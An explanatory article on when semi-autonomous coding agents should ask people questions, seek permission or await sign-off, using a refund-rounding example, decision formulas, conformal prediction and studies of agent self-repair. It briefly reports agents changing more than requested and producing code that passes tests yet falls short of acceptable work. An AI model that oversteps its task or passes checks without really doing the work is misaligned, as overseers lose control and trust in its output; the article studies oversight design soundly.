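# Minimising human queries in semi-autonomous AI agents while keeping human sign-off on outputs

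## What a semi-autonomous agent is and when it turns to a person

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typed commands) or a file editor. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent told to "fix the failing tests" opens files, changes them, runs the program and reacts to what happens. A semi-autonomous agent does most of these steps alone but turns to a person at set points or when it judges that it must. Programmers were the first to adopt these agents, and most of the evidence about them comes from programming, where results are easier to check than in law or medicine.

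### The agent loop

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into a language model and a harness, which is ordinary code around the model. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness and the model interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a long text containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a closing message or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text and sends the whole text back. This can repeat hundreds of times until the model replies with a closing message. That message usually reports a result, but it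 can also be a question to the user.

The agent plans, acts, observes the result and revises. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, lists the steps for fixing a failing test: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The last step matters most here because, until then, the only evidence that the edit was right is the model's own judgment. The second test run supplies what Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls "ground truth" from the environment.

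This loop can run without a person. People become involved only when the designer has required it, when the model generates a question for them, or when someone watching steps in.

### A running example: rounding refunds

An invented online shop sells three mugs for €10.00, and a customer returns one. A third of €10.00 is €3.333…, and the shop's software has been sending such unrounded amounts to the bank, which rejects them. The owner tells an agent, "Refunds come out with fractions of a cent. Please fix the rounding."

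The agent's first attempt crashes on free orders because it divides by the order total. A test catches this within seconds. The second attempt runs, but the code for email receipts has its own copy of the old formula in another file, and no test covers the emails. The agent may notice this if it rereads its work.

The owner's request also leaves the rounding rule open. Rounding down gives €3.33 a mug, so a customer who returns all three one at a time gets €9.99. Rounding up gives €3.34 a mug, or €10.02 in total. Rounding the running total makes the refunds €3.33, €3.34 and €3.33, which add up to exactly €10.00. All three rules remove the fractions, as the owner asked. The owner's choice depends on the shop's terms, its accountant and perhaps how generous the owner wants to be, and none of that is in the code.

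After that, putting the new code on the live shop (deployment) still needs the owner's permission, and somebody has to accept the finished change.

### Five kinds of contact

Clarifying questions, plan approvals and permission prompts are all human queries because the agent stops and waits for a person. Interruptions differ because the person starts them, and sign-off differs because it comes after the agent has finished.

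A clarifying question asks for information the agent lacks, such as which rounding rule to use. Claude Code shows the person one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. Anthropic advises developers building on the same system to add a free-text answer, since the model's options will not always include the right one. Answering may take the owner ten seconds, but the work stays paused until the reply arrives, and an owner who is asleep will not reply before morning. *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for messages from agents to people, distinguishes a choice between options from a request for something missing, such as a file or an access key. Both count as clarifying questions here.

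Plan approval comes earlier, before the agent has changed anything. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024) describes a version in which the person sees the intended steps and the reasoning behind them and comments on them, and the agent revises the plan until the person accepts it. For the shop, a plan might contain the line "round each refund down to the cent", and the owner could object before any code depended on it. However, the owner has a page to read, and the work starts later. The plan also covers only what the agent foresees, so it will leave out the email receipt if the agent has not yet come across it.

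An agent may have all the information it needs and still show a permission prompt, because someone must allow the particular action it is about to take. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, shows the person the name of the tool, the exact arguments (what the command will act on) and the reason for the request. The basic answer is yes or no, though Anthropic also lets people edit the command, refuse with an explanation, or approve all matching commands from then on. Each prompt takes only a few seconds to answer, but a long session can produce dozens, and each one halts the work.

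Asking for approval is different from asking a question because the agent needs authority, not information. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an agent can need from a person into capabilities, information and authority. The shop's owner may know less than the agent about the deployment command, but the owner has the right to approve it, which the agent can't gain through any amount of testing.

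Designers therefore tend to base permission prompts on the action rather than on how uncertain the agent is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but generally not for reading files or searching the web. It also recommends approval for expensive actions, and closer scrutiny of actions that are new or affect other people. Claude Code partly follows this logic. It saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but it saves no copy of a remote database or a live website.

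To interrupt an agent, a person has to watch a running account of its steps and decide whether to step in. In Claude Code, one key cancels the current tool call, while a typed correction takes effect after that call finishes. The agent keeps working unless it is interrupted, but monitoring it takes the person's attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

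Sign-off is a person's decision to accept or reject the finished output before it takes effect. In software it usually happens on a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the reviewer compares line by line with the old code and that stays out of the shared code until someone merges it. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) sorts coding tools by who starts a pull request and who approves it. Even with tools where the agent starts the pull request, people review it and decide whether to merge it. The agent can work on another task while it waits, so waiting for sign-off delays it less than waiting for an answer to a question, but the review itself is slow. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, the highest share for any of the ten supervision activities.

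Sign-off and permission to deploy are separate, though easy to confuse. The owner could read the rounding change carefully and then approve a deployment command aimed at the wrong server, or check the command without ever looking at the rounding change.

### Which source of feedback comes first

In the design studied here, an agent that is in doubt follows a set order. It first looks for tool feedback, which is any information from outside the model that shows whether a step worked, such as a test result or an error message. If no tool can resolve the doubt, the agent turns to self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own output or plan without new information. If it is still in doubt, it asks a person a clarifying question. A person signs off on the output regardless of which steps the agent took. Permission prompts are not part of this order because they concern authority, although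 designers try to reduce them too.

*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (2023) divides feedback into external signals, which come from the environment or people, and internal signals, which come from the model itself. The survey's grouping is not a ranking by reliability, which would put internal feedback last. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models correcting themselves without outside feedback can do worse on reasoning tasks than if they had left their answers alone.

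The agent reviews its own work before asking a question because rereading the refund code takes seconds, whereas asking the owner might take an afternoon. This is reasonable for the forgotten email receipt, which the model can find in the files. It works poorly for the rounding rule, because an agent that rereads its code and finds it tidy may become confident enough to skip the one question it needed to ask.

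### Why designers want fewer queries, and what worries critics

The obvious reason to limit an agent's queries is delay. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished pull requests ready for review by morning. If an agent stopped to ask a question at 11 p.m. and nobody answered, it could sit idle all night.

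Supervising agents also takes a lot of people's time. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that agents had reduced their workload and also rated at least five of the ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. More requests don't reliably make reviewers more careful, either. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects the reason is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety, and that it matters more whether people are in a position to step in. Anthropic sells the agent and gains from longer uninterrupted runs, so its argument deserves some skepticism, but the independent survey also provides evidence of careless approval.

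Critics worry first about assumptions nobody sees. The order of preference applies only once the agent registers a doubt. If the agent simply takes "fix the rounding" to mean "round down", it has no reason to ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of thousands of real coding sessions, concludes that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that errors typically surface only when users actively inspect the output. Baumann and colleagues think that agents' independence may be growing more quickly than their judgment about when to ask for help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers who use agents wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

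The other worry is that people will approve an agent's actions without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among other developers it was 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. These self-reported associations don't establish causes, but they count against the idea that people who delegate more compensate by checking more carefully.

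It is less clear how far this applies to sign-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. People may look harder when they have something substantial to judge, or the plans may have been wrong more often than the commands.

### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Rejection figures can't settle that, because they leave out how many of the plans or commands were bad. Judging a check takes two numbers. The miss rate is the share of bad actions or outputs that the check lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of good ones that it stops. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to the shop's code, 20 of them bad, and an automated test suite checks them all:

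| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Good changes | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The miss rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and the false-alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Either rate can be made perfect by ignoring the other. An owner who approves everything, for example, has a false-alarm rate of zero but a miss rate of 100%. The 97% approval figure gives neither rate, and if nearly all the commands were harmless, approving nearly all of them was correct.

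The five bad changes that got past the tests go to the owner for sign-off. If the owner misses 20% of them, one reaches the live shop; at 80%, four do. These five may well be harder to spot than average, since the tests already missed them, so a miss rate measured on ordinary bad changes would probably be too low.

The tests don't reveal a wrong rounding rule, because the agent writes them from the same assumption. An agent that assumes "round down" will write tests that expect €3.33, and they will pass. A wrong rule is then a silent defect, an error that the available checks do not reveal, unless the owner spots it at sign-off. Suppose the agent never asks and guesses wrong in one task out of four. Refunds will then be wrong in 5% of such tasks if the owner misses 20% of wrong rules, and in 20% if the owner misses 80%.

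## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

The shop's owner can answer the rounding question in ten seconds, and an agent that guesses instead will sometimes send wrong refunds. Deciding whether to ask means weighing the disruption to the person against the damage a wrong guess is likely to do. Researchers worked out most of this comparison for pattern-recognition systems and calendar software long before language models existed.

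### Abstaining, asking and deferring

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied systems that sort inputs into classes but can abstain on doubtful ones. A person or a further test must then deal with the case, but this is usually less harmful than a mistake. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states Chow's rule as abstaining whenever the expected loss from classifying exceeds the loss from abstaining. If a mistake costs €500 and abstaining costs €10, the system should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10/500, or 2%. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of tumour diagnosis, where mistakes are serious and a reliable answer takes expertise.

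Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, dealt with software that offers help nobody has requested. LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype, read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar, ask, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1 and had the software pick the option with the highest expected value. With invented values, the choice looks like this:

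| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule, the expected value is p for opening the calendar, 0.7 + 0.2p for asking, and 1 − 0.6p for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when p is below 0.375, asking is best between 0.375 and 0.875, and opening the calendar is best above 0.875. The threshold for acting rises when the user is absorbed in other work, because they lose more from an unwanted calendar window, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the software does nothing. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly, though Horvitz points out that anyone who picks a threshold implicitly assumes values like those in the table.

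An agent told to fix the refunds can't reasonably do nothing, so it must choose between acting and asking. The right choice depends partly on whom it would ask. Under Chow's rule, every refusal carries the same penalty, however accurate the person who receives the case. Research on "learning to defer" takes the person's error rate into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should make each prediction. They use samples of the expert's decisions and aim to minimise the combined errors of the classifier and expert. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rejector hands over a case only when the expert is more likely than the classifier to get it right, so even a very unsure classifier should keep a case on which the expert would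 do worse.

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the method to several people, and for the refunds the accountant might well be a better choice than the owner. The method is difficult for a coding agent to use because it needs a record of how each person decided many similar cases, and a small shop has no such record for rounding rules.

### The rule when a person will check the work later

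These older rules don't allow for a later check. An agent whose work goes to sign-off has some protection, because the owner may catch a wrong guess before it takes effect. Five quantities then matter:

- p, the chance that the agent's guess is right
- d, the chance that sign-off catches the error if the guess is wrong (one minus the miss rate of the sign-off)
- L, the loss if the error gets through and takes effect
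- r, the cost of redoing the work if sign-off catches the error
- c, the cost of asking, including the wait for a reply

A right guess costs nothing extra. A wrong guess, which has probability 1 − p, leads to one of two costs. With probability 1 − d the owner misses it and the shop loses L. With probability d the owner catches it and the rework costs r. Asking costs c, and if the answer settles the matter, there is no further cost. So the agent should ask when

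(1 − p)[(1 − d)L + dr] > c

which is the same as asking when p is below 1 − c/[(1 − d)L + dr]. The owner's time at sign-off doesn't appear in the formula because the owner spends it either way.

Suppose a batch of wrong refunds would cost the shop €500, rework €40 and a question €10. The table gives the result for different qualities of sign-off.

| Chance that sign-off catches the error (d) | Expected cost of a wrong guess | Ask if p is below |
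|---|---|---|
| 100% | €40 | 0.75 |
| 80% | €132 | 0.92 |
| 40% | €316 | 0.97 |
| 0% | €500 | 0.98 |

The bottom row, where nobody checks the output afterwards, is Chow's rule. Even in the top row, where the owner catches every mistake, the agent should ask if it is less than 75% sure, because redoing the work costs four times as much as a question.

If an agent is 95% sure of its guess and the owner catches 80% of wrong guesses, guessing has an expected cost of 0.05 × €132, or €6.60, and the agent should go ahead. If the owner catches only 40%, the expected cost rises to €15.80 and the agent should ask, even though it is just as sure of its guess. The agent should ask more questions when the owner catches fewer errors, as long as an error that ships costs more than one the owner catches, which is nearly always the case.

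The relevant d is the catch rate for the particular kind of mistake. A wrong rounding rule, for example, is hard to spot because €3.33 looks like a correct refund. Also, c and d are not really independent, since a person tired by questions may read the finished work less carefully.

### How many extra questions a weaker sign-off requires

The effect of moving the agent's confidence threshold from 0.92 to 0.97 depends on how many tasks fall between the two values, which a risk-coverage curve can show. Coverage is the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking, and risk is the share of those tasks that it gets wrong. To draw the curve, a designer sorts past tasks by the agent's confidence and works out the error rate for the most confident 10%, the most confident 20%, and so on. If the agent's confidence carries any information, risk rises with coverage.

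Here is an invented record of 100 tasks in which the agent guessed every time:

| Tasks, sorted by confidence | Wrong guesses | Error rate in this group | Risk up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Next 20 | 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Least confident 20 | 8 | 40% | 10% |

With the shop's costs and a sign-off that catches 80% of errors, the agent can tolerate a 7.6% chance of being wrong, so it should ask only about the last 20 tasks. If the sign-off catches only 40%, the agent can tolerate a 3.2% chance and should also ask about the middle 20. The expected cost would then be €716 with 40 questions, compared with €832 with only 20 (€200 for questions and €632 for two wrong guesses).

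A designer who looked only at the last column could easily misjudge whether to ask. Overall risk at 80% coverage is 2.5%, below the 3.2% limit, but that average includes a middle group with a 5% error rate, where the benefit of each question outweighs the burden of asking it.

### What the answer would have to change

The formula applies only when the answer tells the agent which action is right. Some answers only narrow the possibilities, and others make no difference to what the agent should do. Decision theory covers all these cases with the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the result if the agent hears the answer before acting. A question is worth asking if this value outweighs the downsides of asking.

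*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark built around this idea. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff, in which a human or simulated operator holds facts missing from the agent's records. An optimisation program calculates how much each fact matters. In one task, a candy maker wants the most profitable blend of ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking. The true price of maltose does change the best blend.

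Four leading models showed little ability to tell which facts mattered, uncovering 39–52% of those that changed the best plan and 32–41% of those that did not. When facts were missing, 58–98% of their first plans were unworkable, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start. This suggests that the models could mostly plan but often didn't ask for the facts they needed.

One remedy is to have the agent estimate the value of each question explicitly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, do this in four steps:

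1. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each possible answer is.
3. It revises its probabilities as if it had received each answer, and works out how good its best action would then be.
4. It asks the question with the largest expected gain after subtracting the cost, or acts if no question has a positive net gain.

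The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The alternatives included the simpler policy of asking until confidence passes a fixed threshold. In one set of tests, the best such threshold was 0.9 when the penalty for asking was low and 0.5 when it was ten times as high. The ask-or-proceed formula also implies that no single confidence level is right for every task.

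The method did worse when the cost per question was high. At the highest cost tested, the value-of-information agent scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0, so the agent was still asking questions whose benefit was smaller than their cost. This result matters to designers who want very few interruptions, because the agent asked too many questions when restraint mattered most.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, the method that comes closest to the formula with sign-off because it allows for the user correcting the agent afterwards. REVOIR compares the value of asking now with the value of acting, receiving a correction if the action was wrong, and acting again. In a question-answering test with a small model, it asked fewer questions once users could make corrections, and it needed fewer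 questions and corrections combined than every other method. At its most accurate, a version that asked simply to reduce uncertainty used 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, against 3.6 for REVOIR, and scored almost the same (0.58 against 0.57).

REVOIR's saving depends on optimistic assumptions about the person checking. It estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the probability of the agent's leading interpretation, which roughly amounts to assuming that users catch every mistake (d = 100%). The users were also simulated, by a language model that was given the right interpretation. Real people may be less helpful. Tang, Fan and colleagues collected 79 sessions with 19 participants and found that after a wrong plan, people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. Most plans did become workable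 within two revisions, but a rejection that doesn't explain what is wrong makes rework harder, and a higher r is another reason to ask first.

### Conformal prediction and the KnowNo robot

All these calculations depend on p, and a language model's stated confidence may be badly off. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee even when that confidence is inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person for help.

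Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo first has a language model write four possible next steps, and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps every option above a cutoff. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one does, the robot asks the person to choose.

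The cutoff comes from a calibration step. The researchers collect 400 example scenarios, label the right option in each, and record the probability the model gave it. Each scenario's score is one minus that probability. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method sorts the 400 scores from low to high and takes the 341st. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. When both plastic (0.48) and metal (0.41) remain, the robot asks. If plastic is at 0.75 and metal at 0.15, only plastic remains, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

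The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of being no higher than the 341st score, in which case the robot keeps the right option. If the person then picks that option, the robot chooses correctly at least 85% of the time. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cutoff so that one calibration set can serve for many later tasks with 99% confidence. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each sequence by its worst step, and the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

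This argument holds even for a poor model, which leaves more options above the cutoff and so produces more questions. In the kitchen tasks, KnowNo needed help 67% of the time with one of Google's PaLM 2 models and 86% of the time with the weaker GPT-3.5. The rate of correct plans was about the same.

The argument requires new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks, and people to give correct help. The first condition is hard for a coding agent to meet because every codebase is different, and 400 labelled examples from other companies' software may be a poor match for this shop's refunds. The second is also doubtful, because people in the Ask2Decide sessions often left out the fact that mattered. Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot can carry out the chosen action and that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly.

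Guaranteeing a success rate can also take a lot of human help. In a food-sorting test with a physical robot and a target of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler method with similar success asked at 72% of steps and in every trial, so KnowNo asked fewer questions, but someone still had to stay nearby to answer them. Newer models would presumably do better than those of 2023.

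The target rate also counts all failures equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl. A designer could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but would then have to judge how bad an error would be, which L and d represent in the ask-or-proceed formula.

### How working agents estimate the benefit of asking

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA, an agent that uses a much rougher estimate of p. ARIA judges whether customers of TikTok Pay, a payment service, are people on a watchlist. After a first judgment, it answers a fixed set of questions about its own reasoning, including what it has assumed, whether it has the right knowledge and how it handled similar cases. It uses the answers to rate its confidence as High, Moderate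 or Low. If the rating is Moderate or Low and its query budget has not run out, it asks a compliance expert and stores the reply for later cases.

He and colleagues tested ARIA with and without self-questioning on 11,846 real cases, of which 156 were true matches. Limited to 100 queries, ARIA found 130 of the matches with self-questioning and 127 without it. Self-questioning also reduced false alarms by about 120. The overall improvement is small, and the three extra matches could easily be luck.

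With no limit on queries, ARIA made 3,121 and still missed about 6% of the true matches, or nine people. It also wrongly flagged nearly 1,400 of the 11,690 customers who were not on the list. If it made one query per case and got every case it asked about right, ARIA was wrong in about 16% of the cases it rated High. With the shop's costs and an 80% catch rate at sign-off, not asking is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong in fewer than 8% of the cases it doesn't ask about.

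*A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (Daull, Bellot and colleagues, 2025) assumes that expert time is limited. Its system uses four agents to write software tools for drafting scientific documents, and a person can step in before or after any agent's turn. Each possible intervention has a predicted benefit and a duration in minutes. The system should choose the interventions with the largest total benefit that fit into the available time, and call on the person only when an agent's chance of success is below a minimum that depends on the risk. This suits an owner who has half an hour a day for questions, because asking one question then means losing the benefit of another.

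In the version Daull and colleagues built, however, people set the trigger for asking by hand or with simple heuristics, so the experiments don't test the formula. The results do suggest that early help is more useful. Fifty minutes of human guidance followed by ten minutes of automatic work scored 46.9 on a measure of similarity to real papers, against 36.8 for an hour of automatic work and 33.5 for an hour with a person involved throughout, but each arrangement was run only three times. Mistaken advice early in a session also spread through the later work, so asking a person doesn't always resolve the question.

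### Where the rule fails

The most obvious weakness is that p may be wrong. Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. If sign-off catches 80% of errors, the calculated expected cost of guessing is €6.60, so the agent goes ahead without asking. The true expected cost is €26.40, well above the €10 cost of a question. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less accurate for medical diagnosis, where their experiment set the stakes ten times higher.

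Letting the model think for longer may not help it decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini without giving it an explicit rule for asking, and above the lowest settings it asked very few questions. They suggest that models spend the extra reasoning on improving the answer rather than on considering whether a question would help. If an agent asks fewer questions after its reasoning effort is raised, that doesn't necessarily mean it needs less help.

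The loss L is often unknown as well. The agent can read the refund code, but it can't see how many customers would complain or what the accountant would charge to fix the books. Dong and colleagues supplied the stakes themselves in their experiments. A real agent can manage without an exact figure by calculating the loss above which asking is worthwhile. For an agent that is 95% sure, this threshold is €840 at an 80% catch rate and about €307 at a 40% catch rate. The agent then only has to judge whether wrong refunds could plausibly cost more than the threshold. The owner could also state in advance which parts of the shop are expensive to get wrong.

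Better estimates of p and L don't help with gaps the agent never notices, such as an assumed rounding rule, because the agent has no second option to compare. KnowNo's "option not listed here" is a partial safeguard, since it works only if the model gives that option enough probability. A general question at the end may not reveal these gaps either. In Ask2Decide, the operator answers only questions about specific objects, so "any other constraints?" gets no useful answer, while asking when vehicle 1 must be back reveals a deadline that changes the plan. Real owners will often volunteer more, but they can't mention a second copy of the refund formula if they don't know it exists.

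An unnoticed error that reaches sign-off has an expected cost of the full (1 − d)L + dr, however cheap questions are, because the agent never weighs that cost against the cost of asking. With the shop's figures, each such error costs an average of €132 if the owner catches 80% of them and €316 if the owner catches 40%.

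## Using tests and other tool feedback instead of a person

Tool feedback can expose errors the agent hasn't noticed, because a program that divides by zero crashes whether or not the agent doubted the code. Running a test also takes seconds and interrupts nobody, so an agent with good tests can settle many doubts it would otherwise have to ask a person about.

### Acting, reading the result and repairing

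The shop's agent might start by writing a test in which a customer returns one of three mugs and the refund must have at most two decimal places. It runs the test before changing the code, and the test fails because the refund comes out as €3.3333. This confirms that the test detects the problem the owner complained about. The agent then changes the formula and runs the shop's whole test suite. The new test passes, but an older one for free orders crashes with a "division by zero" message and a line number. The agent opens that line, adds a rule for orders with a total of zero and runs the whole suite again. Finally, it opens the refund page in a test copy of the shop and takes a screenshot, which shows €3.33.

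SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, grades agents in much the same way. According to the research group Epoch AI, it runs two sets of tests on each proposed fix. "Fail-to-Pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. "Pass-to-Pass" tests already pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, which helps catch fixes that break something else.

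Each kind of feedback settles some doubts and leaves others open:

| Feedback | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The code gave the expected output for the inputs tried | Whether the expectation was right, and what happens with other inputs |
| Error message | Something failed, and usually where | The underlying cause, and any error that doesn't stop the program |
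| Search result | Somebody published this statement or piece of code | Whether it is correct, up to date and relevant to this shop |
| Screenshot | What was on the screen at that moment | What the software stored or sent elsewhere |

The refund page could show €3.33 while the software still sends €3.3333 to the bank. A web search might find a tax authority's rounding convention, but not whether the owner wants to follow it.

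### How often agents repair their own errors

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this loop works without help. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 traces, or step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations. 986 traces come from office, browser and multi-application tasks on a desktop computer, and 273 come from tasks on websites. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every one. An error counted as repaired when a later observation showed that the agent had removed the problem by itself.

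In one trace, an agent searching for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

The agents made 1,403 errors and repaired 725 of them, or 52%. They repaired 54.8% of their errors on the desktop and 32.8% on websites. Part of that gap may reflect missed repairs, because the researchers counted a repair only when they could find evidence of it, and the website traces had no screenshots.

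The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, but the slowest took 78. Agents typically noticed an error within about a step, if they visibly noticed it at all, while the time they took to fix it varied more.

The models differed both in how many errors they made and in how many they repaired:

| Model | Traces | Errors | Share repaired | Errors left unrepaired per 100 traces |
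|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (desktop) | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (desktop) | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5 (desktop) | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5 (websites) | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired, because it made fewer errors. Three of the four models date from 2025, and newer models presumably do better. The two Claude models came out in the same year, and on tasks where all three desktop models made errors, the later one repaired 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for the earlier one.

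Agents were more likely to finish a task when they repaired all of its recorded errors, but not when they repaired only some. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every recorded error, 18.0% of those in which they fixed some, and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none. One remaining error can apparently be enough to make a task fail. The comparison is a little unfair to partial repair, since only traces with at least two errors can fall into that group, and tasks that produce several errors are probably harder. Even when agents fixed every recorded error, they failed 40% of the tasks.

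### Waiting or calling a person

These figures suggest that an agent shouldn't call a person as soon as something goes wrong. At least half of the desktop repairs took no more than two steps, so an agent that waited two steps before calling would avoid roughly a quarter of the calls. On websites, waiting three steps would avoid about a sixth. Waiting makes sense when the agent can undo what it does in the meantime. Leaving a misplaced "SEA" for three steps does no harm, but a wrong batch of refunds may have reached the bank by then.

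The agent's record within the same task may also be useful in deciding when it should ask for help. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues think agents reuse what worked the first time, but some types of error may be easy for a given model. In either case, a designer could let the agent carry on with types of error it has already repaired and have it ask for help sooner with others.

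A better policy would call a person only for the errors that the agent won't repair. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that tries to identify them as they occur. It looks at the task and up to five recent steps, and combines classifiers trained on past errors with the verdict of a language model. The results on desktop tasks were:

| Model making the errors | Unrepaired errors that ReCoF flagged | Flags that were correct |
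|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59% | 71% |

If every flag led to a call to a person, about three in ten calls would be about an error the agent was going to fix anyway. Between 25% and 41% of the errors that did need a person would get no call. Simply asking a language model for a prediction found fewer of these errors (57%, 57% and 44%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, ReCoF's advantage on the main combined score was 1.3 percentage points, less than the variation between its training runs.

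Prediction would be harder in practice, because the researchers gave the predictor the step at which each error occurred. An agent that hasn't detected its error has no reason to run the predictor. No one intervened during the experiment, so it is unknown how many of the failed tasks a person's help would have saved.

### A passed test shows only what the test covers

An agent that assumes "round down" could reasonably write the first three tests below. The fourth is one it might never think of.

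| Test | Round down | Round up | Round the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free order gives a refund of €0.00 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A refund has at most two decimal places | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One returned mug gives €3.33 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Three mugs returned one at a time give €10.00 | Fail (€9.99) | Fail (€10.02) | Pass |

The three rules give the same results on the first two tests. The third test excludes rounding up, but only because the agent wrote its assumption into the expected amount. Adding the fourth test would expose the missing cent, but it would be the wrong test if the shop's terms call for rounding each refund down. However many tests the agent adds, somebody has to make the owner's decision before a test can enforce it.

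The untested email receipts are a simpler gap, since the whole suite can pass while customers receive emails promising €3.3333.

When the agent decides whether to ask, a passed test should therefore raise its confidence only about what the test checked. Passing the free-order test is good evidence that free orders no longer crash. If the agent also becomes surer of its rounding rule, p in the ask-or-proceed formula rises for no good reason, and the agent may skip a question worth asking.

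### Code that passes but that maintainers would reject

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how far code that passes tests falls short of acceptable work (METR, 2026). Four maintainers from three open-source projects, who decide what goes into their project's shared code, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks without knowing whether a person or an agent had written them. Nearly all of these pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before.

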